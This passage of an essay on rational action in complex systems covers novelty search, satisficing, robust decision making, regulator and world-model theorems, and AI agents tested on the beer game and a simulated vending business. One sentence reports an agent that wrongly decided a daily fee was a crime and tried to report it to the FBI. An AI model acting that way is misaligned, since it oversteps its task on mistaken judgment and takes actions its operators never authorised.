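A goal can also narrow a search so much that the search never reaches it. In evolutionary computation, a program generates many candidate solutions, keeps those with the highest scores, copies them with small random changes, and repeats. The score normally measures progress towards the objective. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley point out that such a score can be deceptive, meaning that it leads the search into a dead end. They propose novelty search, which ignores the objective during the search and rewards candidates only for behaving in new ways.

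The usual measure of novelty, which the student paper *NOVELEAT* sets out, is the average distance between a new behaviour x and the k most similar earlier ones, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

A made-up maze illustrates the difference. A robot starts 10 metres due south of its goal, and its behaviour is defined as the place where it stops. The corridor straight ahead reaches a dead end after 8 metres. The route to the goal goes 6 metres east, 10 north and 6 west. Three earlier robots drove up the dead end and stopped 8 metres north of the start, 7 metres north, and 8 metres north and 1 east. Two new robots now try the maze, with k set to 3.

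| Where the new robot stops | Straight-line distance to the goal | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| In the dead end, 7 metres north and 1 east of the start | 3.2 metres | 1.1 |
| On the real route, 6 metres east of the start | 11.7 metres | 9.6 |

A search that rewards robots for ending near the goal of a maze keeps a robot stuck in a nearby dead end and discards one that is farther away but on the correct path. Novelty search rewards stopping in the dead end less as more robots stop there, so the search spreads to other parts of the maze.

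Lehman and Stanley tested their method on maze navigation and on making a simulated two-legged body walk. In both tasks, it significantly outperformed the search that rewarded progress towards the objective. They concluded that the best way to solve some problems is to ignore the objective, and admitted that this sounds strange.

Novelty search's advantage doesn't seem to hold everywhere. In *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a student project on NEAT, a method for evolving neural networks, novelty search did substantially worse than objective-based search in every experiment. One student project is weak evidence against a published result, and its settings may have suited novelty search badly, but it does suggest that success depends on the details of the task.

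Novelty search has a more general difficulty with very large search spaces. Another student project, *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, used mazes without outer walls, so that robots could wander off. Novelty search alone struggled to find the goal in a reasonable time, and a score that combined novelty with progress was more efficient than either alone. This is also weak evidence, but it is what one would expect. A walled maze 20 metres square has only 400 one-metre squares where a robot could stop, so a search that keeps looking for new ones soon runs out of squares that aren't the goal, whereas an open field a kilometre square has a million. The council would have even more difficulty if it chose its traffic light timings for their novelty, because 30 junctions with ten possible settings each have 10³⁰ combinations, and it could keep trying new ones indefinitely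 without finding a good one.

### What novelty search refutes

An instrumentalist can say that the mazes discredit only one guide to the goal, the straight-line distance. In the made-up maze, the robot in the dead end has 28 metres of corridor left to travel and the other robot has 16. A search that favoured shorter corridor distances would keep the right robot. But measuring those distances requires a map, and someone who has a map doesn't need to search. Without one, the straight-line distance is poor evidence of progress, and the agent is better off looking for another guide.

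Lehman and Stanley's comparison is itself means-end reasoning, because they judged two methods by how well each performed the task and favoured the one that did better. Under the principle, someone who wants a robot to get through a deceptive maze and knows about their results should use novelty search. The program selects robots without using the goal, just as a doctor reads a dose off a printed card without calculating an expected utility. In both cases, somebody has good reason to think that the procedure serves the end.

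The pragmatist can answer that a maze is too easy a case, because the experimenter chose the goal beforehand and would recognise it at once. Scientists and inventors often can't describe in advance what they will be glad to have found. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, connected their method with natural evolution, which has produced eyes and wings without aiming at either. In Dewey's account of throwing, people likewise saw where things landed before they had anything to aim at.

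The instrumentalist can describe such a search as a means to a vague end, such as finding something useful. This description has some content, because a research funder who pays for projects with no stated application needs a reason to expect a return, usually that earlier projects of this kind produced one. But "find something useful" hardly helps her choose between two such projects. She will recognise a useful discovery when she sees one, but until then she may do better to ask which project is less like those she has already funded.

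## Ways of acting rationally without detailed prediction

The funder who picks the less familiar project follows a rule of thumb because she can't forecast what either project will discover. People often act like this. Someone who buys milk knows how much milk and change she will get, though no economist could model the whole economy that supplies it. Van der Merwe and Broadbent ask why such acts nearly always succeed if complex systems are so hard to predict.

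Van der Merwe and Broadbent think that stability in parts of a complex system would not be enough to explain how people act rationally in it, because people would still have to know which parts are stable. People sometimes get this wrong, as when they carry an umbrella through a long sunny day.

### Rules of thumb for everyday acts

On their account, someone acting in a complex system goes through roughly six stages: setting a goal, surveying the scene, recalling past experience, predicting, deciding and acting. A pedestrian who wants to cross sees a green light and a truck slowing down. She remembers that slowing trucks have stopped before, predicts that this one will too, decides to go, and steps out. The stages overlap, because she keeps watching the truck as she walks.

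Rules for crossing a road hold only if other things are equal. "Look right, left, right" is good advice in South Africa but dangerous in France. A rule can also fail because the road is wet or a truck is overloaded, and nobody could list every exception in advance. Van der Merwe and Broadbent compare this knowledge to a chef's, an example they take from the philosopher Robert Talisse. A chef knows how food behaves in a pan without knowing the chemistry, and she can still correct mistakes and improvise.

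Van der Merwe and Broadbent answer three objections. One is that rules of thumb might be unreliable, since psychologists have documented many errors in human judgement. They reply that natural selection is unlikely to have produced reasoning that fails systematically, and that the errors are exceptions. This is convincing for crossing roads. It is less convincing for the beer game, where players failed badly without being asked any trick questions, because people did not evolve to manage supply chains with a four-week delay.

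Another objection is that rules of thumb would work equally well in a simple world, so complexity plays no part in the account. The reply is that showing how such rules can work in a complex world is still progress. The objection seems right, but it does little to weaken the account, because a rule of thumb works where something repeats, whether or not the system is complex.

The last objection is that people may not have enough rules for every new road, or may not apply them fast enough. Perhaps they simply adjust to their surroundings, as sleep adjusts to day and night. Van der Merwe and Broadbent reply that crossing a road involves a decision, unlike getting sleepy, and that people learn the rules they need. They add that no rule exists where nobody has learned one, which limits their account to fairly familiar situations.

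Van der Merwe had earlier based a conception of rationality on such rules. He treats reasoning as a product of evolution that depends on our senses and movements, and he counts a decision as rational when its outcome fits the agent's goal. He excludes lucky guesses, but he also needs to allow for bad luck, since the best choice on the evidence can still turn out badly.

### Acting on a system is harder

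The pedestrian has practised crossing thousands of times, and each time she learned within seconds whether she had judged the traffic correctly. Drivers also want to avoid hitting her, and the city has installed signals to make them predictable. The council has few of these advantages when it tries to change the traffic itself. It builds a major road perhaps once in a decade and waits years to see the result, and the new road changes the driver behaviour that the council relied on when planning it.

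The difference between acting in a system and acting on it is one of degree. Somebody who sells ten shares acts in the stock market and can count on getting roughly the price on her screen, while a fund that sells a tenth of a large company's shares acts on the market, because its sales push the price down.

Van der Merwe and Broadbent say that acting on a system takes considerable expertise and that people often get it wrong. They don't claim to have solved the council's problem. But nearly all of their critics' best examples are problems like the council's, so explaining everyday success leaves most of the dispute unresolved.

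### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing the perfectly informed "economic man" with an agent whose knowledge and computing power are limited. The classical theory requires a person to know each act's possible outcomes, rank them all, and usually assign them probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity, and his theory of bounded rationality describes what they could do instead.

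An agent can simplify a decision by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. She first identifies some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an act that can lead only to these, and stops when she finds one. Simon later called this satisficing. In chess, a player can look for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent does. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ variations, but with this method he had to examine fewer than 100 in each of two positions he tried.

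In another of Simon's examples, a man selling his house regards $15,000 as acceptable. He would surely rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon notes that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the man has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next.

In that case, satisficing can even be the best possible method. Suppose offers are spread evenly between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for another offer costs $200. If the seller holds an offer of r, one more offer improves on it by an average of

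(20,000 − r)² ÷ 20,000

dollars. This equals $200 when r is $18,000, so he should take the first offer of at least that much. But the calculation requires him to know how offers are distributed. If he doesn't, he can start with a price that seems reasonable and lower it when no buyers come.

### Simple rules and fitted models

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer developed Simon's idea into what he calls ecological rationality, which judges a rule by how well it suits the environment in which people use it. Van der Merwe borrows Gigerenzer's example of a baseball player catching a high ball. The player fixes her eyes on the ball, starts running, and adjusts her speed to keep the angle of her gaze constant, without calculating where the ball will land.

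This works because, to keep the angle constant, she has to close the horizontal distance to the ball in proportion to its height. If the falling ball is 20 metres above her eyes and 10 metres away along the ground, she has to be 5 metres away when it is 10 metres up, and 1 metre away when it is 2 metres up. When the ball reaches eye level, the distance is zero. Wind and spin may change its path, but she corrects for them without knowing it. Her rule is a policy, meaning that it specifies what to do in each situation that may arise instead of a fixed sequence of acts. It fails if she can't run fast enough.

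Simple rules can also beat statistical models at prediction. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared several methods on 20 real data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher drop-out rate. "Take the best" uses only the most reliable clue on which the two schools differ. "Tallying" counts the clues in favour of each school, regardless of their reliability. Multiple regression estimates a weight for every clue.

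| Method | Correct on the data used to fit it | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the old data best and predicted the new data worst. The usual explanation is that a prediction's error has several sources:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average across the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much those predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is the error that no method can remove. A flexible model has less bias than a simple rule but more variance, because it also fits random variation in its sample.

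Suppose the council knows that retiming traffic lights saves an average of 40 seconds per journey across the city, and that districts typically differ from this average by 10 seconds. A week's trial in one district measures the saving there with a typical error of 30 seconds. The council's expected squared error is 100 if it ignores the trial and uses the city average, and 900 if it relies on the trial. The trial would have to run for nine weeks to be as accurate as the city average, and longer to be more accurate.

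Ignoring information therefore helps when data are scarce, as they were in many of the 20 data sets. A statistician could do even better by combining the trial with the average, and such methods are stronger competitors to simple rules than plain regression. The result also depends on new cases resembling old ones, and nobody has shown that tallying would predict the effects of a road unlike any other.

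### Robust decision making

Some decisions have to be made without a tested rule or reliable probabilities, a situation that engineers and policy analysts call deep uncertainty. Thorstad, in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, gives the example of the wall that protects London from the Thames. It has to last until 2100, but climate models can't reliably predict how high the water will be. A wall that is too low could let the city flood, and one that is too high would waste taxpayers' money.

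Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for such problems. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. For the wall, the method would go roughly as follows:

1. Agree on the goals, the options and the main uncertainties, and build a model that connects them. The options might be several heights of wall, and the uncertainties might include water levels and where people will build.
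2. Run the model for every option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without deciding which future is most likely.
3. Find the conditions under which each option fails. A certain wall might fail only if the water rises quickly and many people move to the riverside.
4. Compare the options, including what each gives up in futures where another would do better.
5. Use the failures to design better options, then test these too. One might be to build a moderate wall on wide foundations and raise it when the water reaches a certain mark.

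*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early use of the method by Robalino and Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and both together. Their model of the economy had 30 uncertain settings, and a search program selected 1,611 plausible combinations of them. Using both policies did better than the tax alone unless climate damage was low or new technologies would have spread easily without help. The researchers then searched the remaining combinations for counterexamples and found none.

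That result depends on the model including the possibilities that matter. If all 1,611 futures omit some effect of subsidies, testing the policy in them won't reveal it.

### Choosing by regret

Studies of this kind often compare options by regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. Suppose a town is choosing between two flood policies. Policy A allows many houses by the river, and policy B allows fewer and adds a higher wall. The payoffs are in millions of pounds.

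| Rise in the river | A pays | B pays | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Moderate | 90 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Large | −50 | 40 | 90 | 0 |
| Largest regret | | | 90 | 30 |

The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is B. The expected utility formula needs the probability p of a large rise. A gains 30 over B if the rise is small or moderate and loses 90 if it is large, so A is better in expectation when

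30(1 − p) − 90p > 0

or when p is below one quarter. The town therefore doesn't need an exact probability. It only needs to judge whether a large rise is more or less likely than one in four, and its experts may agree on that while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

Minimax regret has serious drawbacks. The town would choose B under this rule even if it knew that the chance of a large rise was one in a million. The choice also depends heavily on which futures the planners list. If they had left out the large rise as too far-fetched, the town would have chosen A.

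Adding an option that nobody wants can also reverse the choice. Suppose a developer proposes policy C, with payoffs of 170, 0 and −60. If the rise is small, the best possible payoff is now 170, so B's largest regret is now 100. A's largest regret is still 90, and C's is 100. The rule now ranks A above B, though neither has changed and the town will reject C anyway.

Analysts who use robust decision making seldom rely on this rule alone. They often prefer the option that does well enough in the widest range of futures, which philosophers call robust satisficing. If anything above 30 is good enough, B succeeds in all three futures and A in two. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that this method implicitly relies on probabilities. Analysts have to count or measure futures to say that an option succeeds in more of them, and giving each future equal weight looks much like giving each the same probability.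 If the planners divide the large rise into one caused by rain and one caused by storms, A's success rate falls from two futures in three to two in four.

They find the problem easier to address when analysts compare probability assignments instead of possible futures. If the evidence doesn't single out one correct assignment, a measure of how many assignments favour an option isn't a probability that one of them is correct.

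They also argue for seeking options that are good enough rather than best. They treat each probability assignment as a voter. If 60 per cent prefer a mixture of tax and subsidy and 40 per cent prefer the tax alone, the mixture wins. But if there are two similar mixtures and each gets 30 per cent, the tax wins. If voters instead approve every policy they find satisfactory, most who approve one mixture will approve the other, so a split vote no longer makes the tax win.

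### Small steps

The council could also make one small change at a time and watch what happens. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended this in the 1940s as "piecemeal social engineering", which he contrasted with attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. Reformers can compare the result of each small change with what they expected, but if they change everything at once, they can't tell which change caused which result.

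The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials mostly act without detailed prediction already, and that they are right to. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, he described how they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, so they need to predict only the effects of those differences. They also leave many consequences for other agencies to look after. Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that this works only if present policies are fairly satisfactory and both the problems and the available means change slowly. A government facing a new epidemic, for example, can't rely on small adjustments to last year's policy.

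The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues turned learning by trial into a formal method, adaptive management, in the 1970s. Managers write down competing models of an ecosystem, choose measures partly for what they can learn from them, monitor the results and revise their confidence in each model. The United States Fish and Wildlife Service has set the rules for hunting mallards in this way since 1995. It began with four models, which made different assumptions about how hunting and crowding affect the ducks, and gave them equal weight. Each year it compares the models' predictions with a count of the birds and gives more weight to the models that predicted well.

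Few projects have carried adaptive management through. Carl Walters, one of its founders, reported in 1997 that he had taken part in 25 attempts to plan it for rivers and coasts. Only seven led to large experiments, and only two of these had a sound design. In 2013, Martin Westgate and colleagues reviewed 1,336 articles on adaptive management and found 54 projects that claimed to practise it, of which only 13 met their criteria and had published monitoring data. These figures show that organisations find the method hard to carry out, perhaps because monitoring is expensive and managers who run an experiment have to admit that they don't know what will work. Neither study's figures measure how well the method works when done properly.

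### When a small trial misleads

Even a well-run trial can give the wrong answer. A geneticist who removed gene A from one cell and gene B from another would conclude that neither matters, and a council that opened the free shortcut to only ten drivers would think it a success. Trials are safest where parts interact weakly and the full-scale measure will work the same way as the trial.

Thresholds cause a different problem. Suppose a stock of x thousand tonnes of fish grows each year by

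0.4x(1 − x/1000)

thousand tonnes, and the authorities raise the permitted catch by small steps, waiting each time for the stock to settle.

| Yearly catch (thousand tonnes) | Stock once it settles |
|---|---|
| 60 | 816 |
| 70 | 774 |
| 80 | 724 |
| 90 | 658 |
| 100 | 500 |
| 110 | 0 |

The last step is no larger than the others, but it removes more fish than the stock can ever replace. The decline is also hard to recognise at first. The stock falls by only 2 per cent in the first year at 110 and by about a tenth after five years, which could be bad luck or an error in the count. If the authorities then go back to a catch of 100, the smaller stock replaces only 99 a year, so it continues to shrink. If they keep the catch at 110, the fish are gone in about twenty years.

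Careful authorities would notice that each earlier step had reduced the stock by more than the one before, and would stop sooner. But they would have to wait for the stock to settle, which takes decades near the threshold. Real stocks are also harder to count. Canada closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992 after the stock collapsed, and ended the moratorium only in 2024.

When harm may be irreversible, it makes sense to stay well away from a suspected threshold, or to run trials where failure would be tolerable, such as in one lake out of fifty. Trial and error can replace much of the prediction that planning would otherwise need, but both precautions still require some idea of where the danger lies and which errors would be survivable.

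### A different principle, or a way of following the same one?

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose robust satisficing as a new standard of rationality, to replace maximising utility when uncertainty is deep. An agent following this standard decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. They think trying to maximise utility in such conditions may be "self-deceptive", presumably because people have to invent the probabilities that the calculation requires.

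Thorstad, by contrast, regards robust decision making as a procedure rather than a standard. He sees it as a heuristic for institutions, which can hire analysts, hold lengthy discussions and have to explain their decisions to others. Like other heuristics, it leaves out some relevant information, but it covers in detail how people search for options and revise their models. It is also more general than most rules that organisations use. For example, the technology company Cisco's rule of buying only firms with at most 75 employees, at least 75 per cent of them engineers, could not be used to plan a flood wall.

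If robust satisficing is a procedure, we would want evidence that it works. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that there is hardly any for decisions whose effects last for decades, because the method is too new. They therefore think the case for it has to rest largely on whether it is intuitively plausible as a norm. Intuitive plausibility is a weak basis for choosing a flood wall, but calculating expected utility from invented probabilities has no better record over such periods.

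The two answers conflict less than they seem to. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the developers of robust decision making accept that people should maximise expected utility when they know the risks well. If the town knew that the chance of a large rise was one in ten, the developers could recommend policy A. So robust satisficing competes with the expected utility version of the principle only when the probabilities are unavailable. Even then, the town is still looking for the best means to its ends, but it uses a different criterion and chooses B because of what B would do for those ends in each possible future.

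Lindblom's muddling through is perhaps a better candidate for an alternative to instrumental rationality, although the people involved may still reason instrumentally. Lindblom judges a policy by whether people agree on it, and they can agree without sharing an end. A parent may support a lower speed limit outside the school because she fears for her child, and a shopkeeper may support it because slower drivers are more likely to stop and buy something. The council can adopt the limit without deciding what it is for. But the parent and the shopkeeper each support it as a means to their own end, and either might withdraw that support if the limit didn't work.

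## What artificial agents can know and plan in complex systems

A parent can check whether a lower speed limit works by watching the cars outside the school, without a model of the town's traffic. Many artificial agents also start work without being given a model of their surroundings. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes current agents as large neural networks, often language models, that observe, reason and act in a loop. People give them a goal and some tools, but nobody specifies in advance how everything they encounter will behave. An agent that succeeds may have learned a model in training, or it may have managed without one. If success requires a model of causes, no agent can do well where the causes can't be learned.

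### The good regulator theorem

In cybernetics, Conant and Ashby (1970) made an early attempt to prove that success requires a model in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They considered regulators such as an airport control tower, which has to keep outcomes steady while the rest of the system varies. When the system is in state s, the regulator responds with an act r, and the two together produce an outcome. Conant and Ashby measured success by the Shannon entropy of the outcomes, which is lowest when the outcome is always the same. They proved that the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy always does the same thing in the same state, so its act is a function of the state, r = h(s). They called such a regulator a model of the system.

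The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a regulator whose outcomes have the lowest possible entropy sometimes does one thing and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. Choosing the act with the more common outcome more often would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy. For example, changing a 60:40 split between two outcomes to 70:30 lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. This contradicts the assumption that the entropy was already as low as possible. A best regulator can therefore vary its act in a given state only where the outcome is the same either way, and this variation is needless complexity.

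The good regulator theorem shows much less than the title of its paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", suggests. The theorem counts a function from the system's states to the regulator's acts as a model, even if the function is constant, so a gatekeeper who shuts the floodgate whatever the river does would count as a model of the river. It also judges regulation by how low the entropy of the outcome is, which rewards constancy whether or not the outcome is good. A heating system that keeps a house at exactly −5 degrees regulates it perfectly by this measure. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes a regulator with perfect knowledge of the system's state, which removes most of the need for a model.

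Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator needs a model of the system it regulates. The regulator must make the best possible decisions, receive information in two rounds, and store as little as possible in between. The problem it has to solve must also depend on the second round, and must be able to be any of a wide range of problems. A doctor writing a short note for the night shift is in roughly this position, because she doesn't know which question will come up. The shortest note that serves for every question contains only the probabilities of the patient's possible conditions.

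*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can always interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as it senses more. But these beliefs may be trivial, and a different observer might attribute different ones, so the theorem is of little help in judging whether a machine understands an economy.

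### Agents that cope with many changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, obtained a stronger result by requiring the agent to keep making good decisions after its environment changes, without further training. They measure the agent's regret, the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If regret stays low under a sufficiently large set of changes, an approximate causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility can be reconstructed from its choices. The model becomes exact as regret falls to zero.

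For example, an observer could extract such a model from a machine that scores a point for correctly guessing whether a pavement is wet. Before each guess, the observer tells the machine that with probability p somebody has soaked the pavement, and that otherwise it is an ordinary day. The machine guesses "dry" when p is small and "wet" once p exceeds 0.375. If its guesses are the best possible, the pavement must be equally likely to be wet or dry when p is 0.375. The pavement is therefore wet on ordinary days with probability 0.2, since 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

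The observer now tells the machine instead that, with probability p, somebody has switched the sprinkler on, and the machine changes its guess at p = 0.5. Then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5w = 0.5, so w, the chance of a wet pavement when somebody switches on the sprinkler, is 0.8. The observer has found this probability given an intervention from the machine's guesses alone. The general proof uses many such mixtures to recover the whole network of causes.

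### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions change their surroundings, unlike the guesses of the machine on the pavement. People use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues use it to mean the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

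Their agent can pursue many goals, each of which may consist of up to n smaller goals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can set it goals and watch what it does can then estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals for 50 attempts at opening a stiff door. Its first act commits it either to the door opening at most k times or to the door opening more than k times. If the agent switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 35, the door must open on roughly 70 per cent of attempts.

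If δ is 0.1 and P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.105 for goals of up to 51 steps and at most 0.053 for goals of up to 201 steps. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have learned a more accurate model. But if P is only 0.01, the bound for 51 steps is 0.021, about twice P. Such an agent could be quite wrong about rare events, such as the collapse of a fishery or a run on a bank.

Agents that care only about the next state don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody could infer anything about those probabilities from its choices. An agent with one narrow goal can also fall outside the theorem. The baseball player who keeps her gaze at a constant angle catches the ball without predicting its path, but this rule won't help her with other tasks.

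Both theorems rest on strong assumptions.

| Assumption | Result that needs it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's act doesn't affect its surroundings | Richens and Everitt | Widening a road or treating a patient |
| The agent copes with changes to every relevant variable | Richens and Everitt | Agents that work well only in familiar conditions |
| Causes form no loops | Richens and Everitt | Feedback, unless the model dates each value |
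| The agent observes the complete state | Richens and colleagues | Hidden stocks, private plans and unreported loans |
| Probabilities never change | Richens and colleagues | Drivers who learn, unless their habits count as part of the state |
| Every state can be reached from every other | Richens and colleagues | Extinction and other irreversible losses |

Richens and Everitt expect their proof to hold without the first of these assumptions, which they adopted mainly for simplicity. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens others. Its agents can choose at random, need only do well on average, and may observe just part of the state. Agents that observe only part of the state must still remember whatever distinguishes situations that require different predictions, but only where the distinction matters to their tasks. For example, an agent that has never had to deal with a bank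 run may do very well without knowing anything about one.

Nayebi also proves that even a perfect agent of this kind doesn't need to know counterfactuals. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. An agent that knows only the effects of interventions can't tell these cases apart, but it doesn't need to if its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover.

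These results don't require effects to be proportional to their causes, or causes to be separable from one another, but they do require causes to repeat. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent for a wide range of long tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. If critics of linear causality are right that causes in some system never repeat, no agent can be generally competent there, though it might still achieve a few narrow goals. We can't tell from the theorems whether an economy is such a system.

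### Why a longer plan can be worse

An agent with an imperfect model can sometimes do better by looking less far ahead, because it predicts each step from its own earlier predictions and the errors compound. Suppose a company is choosing between two ordering plans. Plan A would earn £8,000 more than plan B in the first month, £4,000 more in the second, £2,000 in the third and £1,000 in the fourth. The company's estimate of this advantage has a typical error of £2,000 in the first month, and the error doubles every month. The company is therefore more likely to choose plan A, the better plan, if it compares only the first month than if it compares the totals for all four.

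| Months the company looks ahead | True advantage of A | Typical error in the total | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8,000 | £2,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | £12,000 | £4,500 | 99.6% |
| 3 | £14,000 | £9,200 | 94% |
| 4 | £15,000 | £18,400 | 79% |

The figures assume that the monthly errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Each extra month adds a little information and a lot of error. But if most of A's advantage came in the fourth month, looking only one month ahead would be a mistake because it would miss most of that advantage.

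Nan Jiang and colleagues analysed this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). Planning programs commonly multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. A γ of 0.9 makes the program plan about ten steps ahead, and 0.99 about a hundred. The researchers showed that the loss from planning is at most the sum of two parts. The part due to neglecting later rewards shrinks as γ rises, while the part due to errors in the model grows. In small, randomly generated problems, programs with little data did best when they planned over a shorter horizon than the one used to score them, and the best horizon lengthened as they got more data.

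Michael Janner and colleagues used the same idea in 2019, in *When to Trust Your Model*. Their program trained on short simulations from its own learned model, each starting from a situation it had actually encountered. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) extends the idea to language models. It treats their step-by-step reasoning as a dynamical system in which errors spread, and argues that this limits how long a useful chain of reasoning can be.

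### Language models in the beer game

The beer game is a good test of such agents because human players often forget the orders they have already placed. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with copies of a language model, each seeing only its own position. Customers' orders jumped from four cases a week to eight, as in the original game. Each model played 30 games of 25 weeks.

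| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The human baseline came from more than 100 students at Georgia Tech, who had played under the same conditions. Long and colleagues report that, without special training, GPT-5 mini incurred costs 33 per cent lower than the student teams and Qwen-3 4B incurred costs 77 per cent lower. Combined with the averages above, these percentages imply student costs of about 5,900 and 6,900, so the reported figures are not quite consistent. The models' costs are well below the students' on either figure. None of these models was among the strongest of 2026, and older models such as GPT-4o mini had incurred about twice the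 students' costs.

The agents' orders differed from one game to the next even though customers ordered the same amounts in every game, a serious problem that the averages don't show. These differences grew from the retailer to the factory and from week to week. Orders still varied when customers ordered exactly four cases every week, so the variation must have come from the agents.

Long and colleagues asked the model for each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the orders varied as much as before. This method would have reduced the variation if the model had a sound rule but applied it inconsistently. The agents often overreacted to unfilled orders or overlooked beer that was already on its way, mistakes that human players also make.

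Giving each agent a fixed budget ruled out panic buying, which lowered costs by 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini, but only 3 per cent for Qwen. Telling every agent what customers had ordered that week also helped. The stronger models did worse when they received five weeks of past orders and an analysis of how much those orders varied than when they received only the current week's orders.

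Training helped most. Qwen played many simulated games with random customer orders, and training strengthened decisions that led to lower costs than in comparable games. Qwen then did well when demand jumped from four to eight, a pattern it hadn't practised. So the model could learn a good rule from repeated experience, despite the system's delays and feedback.

This success depended on a single model that learned from all four positions. When each position had a separate model trained on its own costs, the variation fell only slightly and extreme orders remained. The second case is more worrying because real supply chains usually consist of separate companies.

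A much simpler method might do as well as the trained model. Sterman's ordering rule incurred about a tenth of the costs of his human players, while the trained Qwen incurred about 15 per cent of the students' costs. The comparison is rough, because the games differed in length and other details and Sterman had tuned his rule to the demand. Even so, a one-line formula is worth trying before a language model in a real supply chain of this kind.

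Alaswad, Alrahhal and Aljaddouh (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, report related failures in an environment whose rules they described entirely in words. Language models lost track of the current state, attempted illegal moves, and looked too few steps ahead. Alaswad and colleagues suggest that training a network to predict text doesn't teach it to follow a changing situation. Their comparison can't establish this, because the other agents trained directly on the environment's states and so had practice in it as well as a different training objective.

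### Running a shop and finishing a long task

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave language models a simulated vending machine to run (Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, *Vending-Bench*, 2025). Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day for the machine's location, and had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but in the worst of its five runs it finished with less than $500.

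The agents typically went wrong after a small mistake, such as assuming that a delivery had arrived when it was still on its way. The agent would then fail to stock the machine and pursue an irrelevant explanation instead of checking again. In one run, Claude decided that the daily fee was a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the agent's memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

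Newer models do considerably better. In a harder version that lasts a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in February 2026, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000.

These results look modest beside the work that agents can now do with computers. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. For GPT-4, released in 2023, this was under four minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

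METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent writing a program can run it, read the error message within seconds and try again, and a failed attempt usually does little harm. The program also doesn't change in response to being studied. A council that changes a road has none of these advantages. METR's figure also measures how long the work takes a person, not how far ahead the agent must predict. Sixteen hours of programming may never require predicting anything beyond the next test, while setting a fishing quota requires predicting several years ahead.

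### Does complexity limit every intelligence?

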